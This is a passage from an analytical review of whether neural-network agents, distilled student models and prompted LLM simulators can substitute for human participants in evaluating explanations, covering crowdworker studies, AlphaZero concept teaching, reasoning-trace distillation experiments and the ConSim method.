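For each of these two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers, 20 per condition. The workers answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback. For the final task, forward simulation on the income data, Chen and colleagues took the human results from Hase and Bansal. This task included Anchors, a method that states a condition under which the model will very probably keep the same output.

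The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the margins are the published 95 per cent margins of error. The agents in the furniture and forward simulation tasks had 1,000 training cases.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| Furniture | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| Furniture | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| Furniture | None | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
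| Data bug | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
| Data bug | GAM | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
| Data bug | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| Data bug | None (model outputs only) | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100 | 81.9 ± 8.8 |
| Forward simulation | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 ± 8.5 |
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7 | 70.7 ± 6.9 |

In the furniture and data-bug tasks, the explanations that helped the agents a lot also helped people. In the furniture task, people did significantly better with LIME than in any other condition. In the data-bug task, they did significantly better with either SHAP or GAM than with LIME or no explanation.

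These results support using agents to screen explanations, because SHAP and GAM scores on furniture and LIME scores on data bugs helped the agents little and gave people no detectable benefit. Chen and colleagues also trained agents to spot models that had been trained on photographs of dogs with the wrong breed labels. The agents reached only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy with saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that mattered to the model, but more than 95 per cent when they received the model's output instead. In an earlier human study of this problem, participants had also relied on the model's output rather than the maps.

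The support for rank order is much narrower. A very large difference between agents matched the direction of a difference between people, but the smaller differences did not. In the furniture task, the agents did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. The averages for people were in the reverse order, although none of the differences between them was significant.

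The evidence is also small, covering only three explanation methods in each of two tasks if forward simulation and the photographs are left out. Someone who knew that one method worked in the furniture task and two in the data-bug task, but guessed which ones, would be right about both tasks one time in nine. Before running the study, Chen and colleagues also expected LIME to do well on the furniture task because of how its scores work, so a researcher who understood the methods might not have needed an agent to choose it.

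### Did the agents and people do the same task?

The forward simulation results may not be another success, because the agents received an explanation of each input they were tested on and Hase and Bansal's participants did not.

Hase and Bansal's LIME explanations could reveal the answer because they included the output predicted by LIME's linear approximation. Chen and colleagues included this output in what they gave their agents, although Hase and Bansal had mentioned it as a reason for keeping explained examples out of the test. When the agents received only LIME's weights, their accuracy with 1,000 training cases fell from 100 to 96.3 per cent, still well above the 88.7 per cent without explanations. With 16 training cases, the agents scored 86.3 per cent with the weights and 82.3 per cent without explanations, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in these figures.

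The human figures do not come purely from forward simulation either, since LIME's gain of about 11 points on the income data combines Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests. On the forward test alone, with the film reviews and the income data combined, LIME raised accuracy by 5.7 points with a margin of error of 9. Anchors raised it by 0.9 points with a margin of more than 10, so neither method can be said to have helped.

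Chen and colleagues left out the three other explanation methods in Hase and Bansal's study on the grounds that none had outperformed LIME or Anchors. However, one had raised people's accuracy on the income data by 5.3 points, compared with 5.0 for Anchors. The other two had raised accuracy by 1.7 and 0.3 points, so testing an agent on them would have been especially useful for showing whether it can screen out methods that do little for people.

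Because of these differences, the forward simulation results are weak evidence for either screening or rank order. Chen and colleagues' own two studies provide stronger evidence, because people and agents both had explanations during the test and answered the same questions.

### Why the agents did better than people

Chen and colleagues warn that an agent's accuracy shows whether an explanation contains the information needed for an answer but does not predict a person's accuracy. They expect people's ability to use that information to depend on other factors, such as the explanation's complexity and how the interface presents it. In their pilot studies, the number of features and the wording of the instructions both mattered.

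In the pilots for the furniture task, participants struggled when each item had three or more features, so the researchers cut the number to two. They did not report agents' results for the harder version, but a network that can read the sign of one score among two can very probably learn to find it among three or four. If so, an explanation in the pilots would have helped a network but not people, and the published match between networks and people depends on the researchers having simplified the task until people could do it. Arora and colleagues describe a similar limit in an earlier study, whose participants could predict the outputs of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight.

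SHAP also suits networks better than people because its scores add up to the model's output. In forward simulation, an agent trained on 1,000 cases used the scores to predict 99.3 per cent of outputs correctly. A person would have to work out that the scores should be added, and then add them for every case. Chen and colleagues suggest that SHAP is promising for forward simulation, but they did not test it on people.

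The instructions affected people in a way that agents could not reproduce. In one pilot, Chen and colleagues explained that a positive score meant that a measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that the price would rise if the measurement increased, an interpretation that works for LIME but not for SHAP. Several said they had followed the strategy in the instructions instead of learning from the feedback. The final instructions said only that the score represented the measurement's contribution to the price, so that participants would have to work out how to use it themselves.

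Some participants in the main study may have made the same mistake. The group with SHAP scores answered only 41.4 per cent of the furniture questions correctly, and the margin of error excludes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A shared misreading of the scores would explain this result, but not why the group without explanations also did worse than guessing in the data-bug task.

An agent that starts with a wrong rule will usually lose it during training, because every wrong answer changes its parameters, but a person may keep the rule through all 15 practice questions. Researchers can therefore use agents to detect that an explanation lacks useful information, but agents are poorly suited to testing whether it will mislead people.

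Scores also varied widely among participants who saw LIME, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 13 to 16 in the other furniture groups. Chen and colleagues believe that many participants, but not all, worked out how to use LIME. If 40 per cent had found the rule and answered every question correctly while the rest guessed, the average would have been 70 per cent, almost exactly the observed figure. On this reading, LIME made the task easy for some people and did not help the rest, though a brief hint about the sign of the score might have helped them.

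The number of training examples explains only part of the gap. With 16 training cases, about as many as the participants had, the usual agent still scored 94.5 per cent with LIME, far better than the participants. Chen and colleagues then repeated the furniture experiment with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees rather than using a neural network. With 16 cases, LightGBM learned nothing, scoring 48 per cent whatever the explanation, but with 64 it scored 99.6 per cent with LIME. A researcher who limited the LightGBM agent to 16 cases to make the comparison fairer would have rejected the one explanation that helped people.

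The agents also helped with the design of the study. In the data-bug task, they scored 100 per cent when given SHAP scores for 1,000 people, 84 per cent with scores for 10 people, and 63 per cent with scores for one person. Chen and colleagues concluded that participants would need to see many scores at once, so they showed them in plots. Asking people to find the bug from a few cases would probably waste their time if a trained network cannot do it.

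### Teaching a network before teaching people

Networks can also help researchers decide what to teach people. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained one network to choose examples that would teach a concept to another. When the two networks were trained together, the teacher's examples worked well for the student but usually made no sense to people. The networks could settle on arbitrary signals, like the full stop and comma that Pruthi and colleagues warn about.

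Milli and colleagues trained a teacher network and a student network in turn so that the two would not develop a private code. The student first learned from random examples, then stayed fixed while the teacher learned which examples suited it best. Because the student could no longer adapt to arbitrary signals, the teacher had to choose examples that were informative in themselves. The resulting strategies resembled ones that people find intuitive, and the researchers also tested them on human learners. If the same student network instead adapts to its teacher during training, it can learn a private code, so its high score is weak evidence that people would learn from the same material.

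In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a student network to select chess concepts for grandmasters. The researchers wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero's play that human players did not yet know. AlphaZero is a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

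They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that its search had considered, and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation and of the worse one. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strongly present at each step of the preferred continuation as at the same step of the worse one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, gives a direction that involves few of the network's internal features. Other positions that satisfied the same constraints served as examples of the concept.

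The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. The researchers wanted a version that could play chess but probably had not learned the concept, so they used one that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the examples, then measured how often the two agreed on the best move in examples left out of its training. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

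Students trained on the concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of playing against itself. However, they also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did, so the examples must have taught them something about playing like AlphaZero in general as well as the particular concept.

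Schut and colleagues then removed concepts that patterns in human games could explain as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could. They taught 13 of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried to solve new puzzles. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

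| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the teaching and 47 per cent after it. In one puzzle from the first phase, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen immediately. That grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of the four new ones after the teaching. Another concept involved valuing space over material. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

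Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much such an average would vary by chance) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Because the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, any set of changes that fits this pattern and averages 0.85 has a standard error of at least about 0.3 across concepts. The average gain is then still more than two standard errors above zero, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

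The grandmaster study had no control like the students' random positions. A grandmaster who had studied an equal number of random positions from AlphaZero's games might also have improved, by learning the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may simply have prompted the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They argue that top players do this anyway and are therefore less likely to be influenced. This is plausible, but a control would still be useful, since part of the student networks' improvement carried over to random positions.

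The score may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles but then chose another, which counted as wrong. The researchers also caution that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching a person. Their student was an earlier version of the teacher network, so it already represented positions in the same way. It learned from move probabilities, whereas the grandmasters saw whole continuations and had four examples per concept.

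The study shows that exceptionally strong players may also be able to learn some of the concepts a network can learn. It does not test rank order, because the researchers did not compare how much the student and the grandmasters gained from each concept. It also does not test screening, because the grandmasters studied none of the 97.6 per cent of candidate concepts that the teachability test removed. Nobody knows how many of those a person could have learned.

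## Explanations that train networks well but are hard for people to follow

Large language models that explain their reasoning in a written trace before they answer are expensive to run, so developers often train a smaller model on a large one's output, a procedure known as distillation. In the usual method, described in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), a teacher model writes a trace and an answer for each problem in a large set. The student model then trains on the problems, traces and answers together, learning to predict the text word by word. Given a new problem, it writes its own trace before it answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), distillation is cheaper and more effective for small models than reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for correct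 answers.

Distillation experiments have unintentionally tested whether networks can stand in for people. In distillation, a student network is trained on another model's reasoning traces, which count as explanations because they are in ordinary language and supposedly show how to reach an answer. To find out what student networks need from these traces, researchers have scrambled them, falsified them and swapped them between problems. The sufficiency claim, that whatever helps a network also helps a person, implies that text no person could use should not help a student network, but in several of these experiments it did.

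### Scrambled rationales

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small language models on multiple-choice questions with rationales written by a larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge; OpenbookQA, which tests elementary science; and QuaRel, which tests reasoning about how one quantity affects another, for instance whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster.

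The researchers put the rationale either before or after the answer, and either kept its words in order or shuffled them. The shuffled rationale for the baseball question begins "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater a". The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | Student | Answers only | Rationale before answer | Shuffled, before answer | Rationale after answer | Shuffled, after answer |
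|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 34.6 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Phi-1.5 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 19.4 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 70.6 | 25.8 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| OpenbookQA | GPT-2 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 41.6 | 70.3 | 70.2 |
| OpenbookQA | Phi-1.5 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2B | 58.2 | 65.9 | 35.2 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 32.9 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
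| QuaRel | Phi-1.5 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 45.3 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| QuaRel | Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.9 | 20.5 | 78.2 | 76.5 |

The rationale's position matters because a language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. A student that has learned to put the rationale first must write one for every new question before it answers. If it was trained on shuffled rationales, it writes a jumble and then has to base its answer on it.

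Some of the collapse probably comes from students that never gave a proper answer. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, but Gemma-2B scored 20.5 per cent. In a related experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced many of the words with a mask symbol, and students often kept writing mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

When the rationale comes after the answer, the student can stop before writing it, so the rationale can affect the answer only through the changes it made to the student's parameters during training. This is close to the test of Pruthi and colleagues, in which students make their predictions without explanations. Rationales placed after the answer raised accuracy by 4 to 16 percentage points, and shuffling them lowered accuracy by at most 3 points.

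A person could still learn something from a shuffled rationale, since "strength", "bodybuilders" and "faster" hint at the reason. But anyone would prefer the original, while the students' scores are almost the same for both.

Wadhwa and colleagues also compared the words that mattered to a network with the words that people thought important. They used integrated gradients to find the 15 words in each rationale that most influenced a model's answer, and placed only those words after the answer. On QuaRel, GPT-2 scored 71.3 per cent with these words, about the same as with full rationales. Crowdworkers then chose up to 15 words they considered necessary for answering the question. With the crowdworkers' words, GPT-2 scored 67.1 per cent, gaining two thirds of the improvement that full rationales gave. The other two student models gained only about a third of it.

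The crowdworkers picked 59 per cent of the words that integrated gradients selected. They also seem to have chosen fewer words, about 12 on average judging from the overlap figures, which may explain part of the difference. Wadhwa and colleagues add that the crowdworkers might have chosen differently if the task had been presented to them in another way.

### Wrong reasoning with right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether the reasoning in a trace has to be correct. Their questions came mainly from CoTemp QA, which gives a list of dated facts about a person and asks which of them held at the same time. One question asks where a man worked while he was also at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

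The researchers built traces by rule, so that they could check every step. A correct trace names the way the two periods are related ("during") and then quotes the fact that answers the question. An incorrect trace names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant fact. The correct answer follows in both cases. The researchers did the same with two other collections, MARCO, which contains real search queries with passages from the web, and bAbI, which tests simple deductions from short texts. The students' accuracy, in per cent, was:

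| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

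On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B did 11 points better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. With 950 test questions, that difference is too large to be due to which questions were in the test. Incorrect traces beat answers alone by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The more surprising result is that the model did about 7.5 points worse after training on correct traces than on answers alone.

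The student's own mistakes may explain this. After training on correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation for only 47 per cent of the test questions and the right fact for 79 per cent. A student that relies on its trace will carry such errors into its answer, while training only on misleading traces should teach a student to ignore them. After training on incorrect traces, Llama-3.2-1B responded to the question about Haigazian University by citing a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but still correctly named the History Museum of Armenia.

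However, students did better with correct traces than with incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, including those for both students on MARCO and for the larger Llama-3.1-8B on CoTemp QA. The experiments therefore do not show that incorrect reasoning is generally better for students.

However, one MARCO result poses a problem for the sufficiency claim. Incorrect traces raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 3.4 to 20.3 per cent. People would not learn to answer search queries from explanations that point to the wrong passage, yet a researcher who looked only at the gain would conclude that these explanations were informative.

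Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a much larger effect in mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. They used a search algorithm called A* to solve 500,000 mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. It recorded each square it considered, along with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. They then trained networks from scratch to write such a record followed by a path through the maze. They trained a second group of networks on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with a different maze's search record.

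On new mazes of the kind used in training, networks trained on paths alone found a valid path 10 per cent of the time. Networks trained on correct records succeeded 80 per cent of the time, and those trained on swapped records 83 per cent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with training mazes that had open areas and loops, networks trained on swapped records solved 95 per cent of one set of cave-like test mazes, while those trained on correct records solved 62 per cent.

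A swapped record contains no information about the maze it accompanies, so it cannot explain the path. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test the records on people, but studying such records seems very unlikely to make anyone better at mazes.

Training on correct records did not reliably teach the network the algorithm either. In a separate test, the researchers gave it mazes that required longer searches than any in training. On the hardest of these, only 52 per cent of the correct paths came with a valid record. A network can therefore benefit from an explanation without learning the procedure it describes.

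### What readers made of the traces

Bhambri and colleagues also asked people about four kinds of traces. For CoTemp QA, they collected traces from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, and kept those that ended in correct answers. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller language model, then wrote a summary and a separate explanation of each trace. The fourth kind was the correct trace built by rule, which the researchers call verifiable.

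They trained four students on each kind of trace and recruited 100 people, who each saw only one kind. Every participant read five questions with answers and traces, and rated the traces from 1 to 5. High scores are good in the first two rows of the table and bad in the last two.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Verifiable traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
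| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |

(The published table calls these figures medians, but the ratings were whole numbers, so they are more likely to be averages.)

Training on R1 traces gave the best accuracy in every student model except Qwen3-8B, but people rated these traces the least interpretable. People rated verifiable traces the most interpretable, although the students trained on them performed worst.

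The traces differed in more than clarity, however. In one example, R1 took about 300 words to work out which of a politician's posts had overlapped, and the verifiable trace took about 40, so participants may have preferred the verifiable trace because it was shorter. In an earlier report of the study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) mention that incorrect traces built by the same rules were also among the worst for training. People would hardly find incorrect traces clear, so shortness or the fixed template could explain why both kinds of trace did poorly.

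A bigger problem is that the study asked participants for ratings but didn't test what they had learned. Someone who found an R1 trace tiring might still have become better at predicting the model's next answer. In Hase and Bansal's study, ratings did not predict performance. Participants in the R1 study also had little to learn about the task, because most adults can already compare dates. The R1 study is good evidence that R1 traces are unpleasant to read, but only weak evidence that people and networks would rank the traces differently by what they learn from them.

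Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning affected later ones. They took reasoning traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded whether the model then wrote a different later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change the later one. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

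One problem asks how far a man runs if he does several sprints a week. The earlier sentence that made the difference to the later one, which states the length of each sprint, was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the numbers.

This test measures whether people can tell how a model uses its trace, which is a question about faithfulness. People might fail it and still learn arithmetic from the trace, or learn to predict the model's answers, as they did in Hong and Roth's experiments. But the test shows that the parts of a trace that matter to a model can be quite different from the parts that matter to a reader.

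### Format, length and extra training signal

Several mechanisms let a network benefit from text that would be of little or no use to a person, and most experiments involve more than one.

Format is the explanation that Bhambri and colleagues favour for their incorrect traces, which had exactly the same structure as the correct ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested it more directly. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 4,618 long traces for mathematics problems, and damaged the traces in various ways. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was:

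| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70 per cent of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of its steps has little effect, which goes too far. Correct traces raised accuracy by 9.6 points, and wrong answers reduced that gain by a third and random digits by nearly half. Still, a student kept more than half of its gain after training on text with statements like "1+1=3", which would exasperate a human reader. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, and it would confuse a person too. People can therefore also learn from format, although they would be much less willing to overlook the nonsense inside it.

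The maze experiments suggest that a student needs a format to be consistent, among other things. In a smaller version with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the records, and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them. A student can learn to disregard the content of records that are always irrelevant, but when only some are irrelevant, it cannot tell which ones to use.

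Longer rationales can help a model because each word it writes before its answer, whatever the word is, gives it another round of computation. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-2 write a fixed number of meaningless symbols before each answer. Accuracy improved up to about 11 symbols, then levelled off and eventually declined, and it never matched the accuracy with real rationales. Extra computation therefore explains only part of the benefit, and none of it when the rationale comes after the answer, because the student has already answered. For a reader, length is mostly a burden, as the ratings of mental demand show.

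Longer text also provides more training signal. A student network trained only on answers predicts a few words per example, while one trained on 300-word traces predicts 300, and each prediction adjusts parameters the network also uses to answer questions. Multitask learning works in a similar way, which may be why even random highlights helped one of Pruthi and colleagues' students.

But the additional words usually have to be relevant. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each rationale with the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer, student models did about as well as with answers alone. The useful words connected the question to the answer, and the models could learn from them in any order. People also make such connections, but mostly by understanding sentences, which they can't do when the words are shuffled.

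### Patterns that people do not see

Students also learn more easily from text that resembles what they would have written themselves. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained students on competition mathematics problems, using solutions written by either people or a larger language model. With the human solutions, which were correct and carefully checked, Gemma-2-2B reached 17 per cent on a test and Llama-3.1-8B 19 per cent, no better than the untrained models had done with four worked examples in the prompt. With the larger model's solutions, both students reached 23 per cent. For Gemma-2-2B, even model-written solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked better than the human ones.

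Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to familiarity. The human solutions were harder for the students to predict at the start of training, and the students did better when a language model had first paraphrased those solutions. Many of the wrong solutions also contained valid steps. Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a difficult number puzzle, where Gemma-2-2B solved 36 per cent of the puzzles after training on correct solutions and 16 per cent after training on wrong ones.

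*Beyond the Answer* (2026) likewise warns that improving the content of a trace need not make it better for a particular student. A person reading two correct solutions can hardly tell which wording is more familiar to a given network, meaning that the network would assign it a higher probability, and has no reason to care. The human-written solutions worked least well here, which is a bad sign for anyone who wants to use such a network to screen textbook explanations.

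The most extreme case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate apparently unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student then showed the trait too. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe the patterns responsible as invisible to human inspection. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that such experiments cannot establish whether the student has acquired the preference itself or only the concept of the animal.

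In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the transfer depended on the teacher and the student starting as the same model. Their theory is that when two networks start with the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's outputs tends to move its parameters in the direction the other's have already moved. This can happen even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the two networks share accidental connections, such as between owls and certain numbers. A person does not have those connections, so cannot learn about owls from the list.

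Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that teacher and student need not start as the same model, but that the preference transfers much more strongly when they do. They used small language models and compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student had started as the same model, 97 per cent of the students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, 19 per cent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

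A teacher that generates its own rationales could pass subliminal patterns to the student, and researchers often fine-tune both from the same pretrained model. Nobody has shown that such patterns contributed to the gains in tests of explanations, but the possibility is another reason to follow Pruthi and colleagues' advice and include students of a different design. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce the risk but not remove it.

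### Distillation was never meant to grade explanations

Someone who uses student networks to evaluate explanations can reply that none of this was a fair test, because developers distil models to get better answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the text a model writes before its answer is there to help the model and shouldn't be expected to make sense to users. They point out that an early version of DeepSeek R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces. When the developers retrained it on readable English traces, its answers became less accurate. On this view, training text and explanations serve different purposes, so it is no surprise that the best training text explains things poorly.

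The reply is fair for most of the experiments with traces. Students trained on R1's output write their own trace before they answer, so the format and length they have learned can help them directly. This cannot happen in Pruthi and colleagues' test. Distillation researchers also score students against the true answers rather than the teacher's outputs, so a student that gets better at mathematics may not have learned anything about its teacher.

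It works less well against Wadhwa and colleagues' rationales that follow the answer. Students trained on these rationales also answer without first reading or writing an explanation, and they still got nearly the whole gain when the rationales were shuffled. The labels were true answers, but a network adjusts its parameters the same way whether the labels come from an answer key or a teacher model, so there is no obvious reason the same thing could not happen in a simulation test.

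Pruthi and colleagues' requirement that explanations be readable would exclude a shuffled rationale. R1's traces, which are in plain sentences, would still meet it, as would a swapped explanation that makes sense for some other input and incorrect traces of the kind that helped Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO.

A better defence is to add control groups to the test. A researcher can train another student on the same explanations after swapping them between inputs, and count only the gain beyond this student's. In the maze experiment, this would have left no gain on the kind of maze used in training, which is the right result if the question is whether the records explain the paths. The subtraction also removes most of the gain that comes from format, length and additional words to predict, because the swapped explanations share these features.

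Shuffling the words is a less suitable control, because a shuffled rationale still contains many of the words that convey the reason. Subtracting its gain would remove part of what a human reader could have used. Neither shuffling words nor swapping explanations between inputs controls for familiarity. The student may learn more from content written in a style it can predict easily than from equally good content in another style. Paraphrasing both sets of explanations with the same language model before training would make the comparison fairer.

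## Language models prompted to predict from explanations

An LLM simulator is a large language model that receives a task description, some examples and their explanations in a prompt, and then predicts another model's outputs. Unlike a student network, which learns from explanations by changing its parameters over hundreds or thousands of examples, an LLM simulator keeps its parameters fixed and can learn about the other model only from the prompt.

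Prompting a language model makes the comparison with people fairer in some ways. The simulator is typically given about 20 examples, much like participants in a human study, so it can't pick up a faint pattern that only shows in 8,000 reviews. It can also follow instructions, so it may be able to use a hint like "The classifier goes by the stars".

The new difficulty is that the simulator can judge a film review without the explanations. Its training data contains many film reviews, quite possibly including the ones in the test. If it relies on that training instead of the explanations, its accuracy reveals little about them.

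### How ConSim works

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used LLM simulators to test concept-based explanations. These describe a classifier by the broader ideas that its internal activity seems to represent, rather than by the words that mattered in one input. The procedure is as follows:

1. The researchers take the classifier's internal activity just before its last layer and look for a set of directions, called concepts, that together reproduce it. They compared five ways of finding them. One was non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows concepts to add up but never to cancel out. Another was the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text with a few concepts out of many.
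2. They describe each concept by the five words that activate it most strongly.
3. They calculate how much each concept contributes to each class, and express the result as one of four signs, from "--" to "++".
4. They put the task description, the class names and the important concepts for each class into a prompt.
5. They add 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts behind each output.
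6. The simulator predicts the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts, which come without explanations.

The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, as in Hase and Bansal's study. The score is the simulation accuracy on the new texts.

One published prompt concerns a classifier that reads short biographies and assigns each to one of ten occupations. Two concepts counted in favour of "dentist". The first consisted of the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", which practically repeat the name of the class. The second consisted of "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". This concept is more informative because it suggests that the classifier associated Indian names and places with dentists. A simulator that used it might predict some of the classifier's mistakes.

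Poché and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in 24,560 settings for about $7, less than Colin and colleagues paid to test one method on people. NMF ranked first overall. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings.

However, GPT-4o-mini did no better with concepts than without them when it could see the real class names. The researchers suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. They had anticipated this problem and also ran a version with anonymised class names, in which "surgeon" became "Class_0". GPT-4o-mini then had to work out what each label stood for, and the concepts clearly helped.

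### Scores above 0.7 without any explanation

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication with four smaller simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. They used six text collections and tested feature attributions and rationales as well as concepts. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but a control condition cast doubt on what the scores measure.

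In that condition, the simulator received only the task description, the class names and the text. Without explanations or any of the classifier's other outputs, it had no information about this particular classifier, but it still scored above 0.7 on several collections.

Such a score requires the simulator to match many of the classifier's errors. Let a be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and b the share of its errors. Since the texts are evenly divided between the two,

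score = (a + b) / 2

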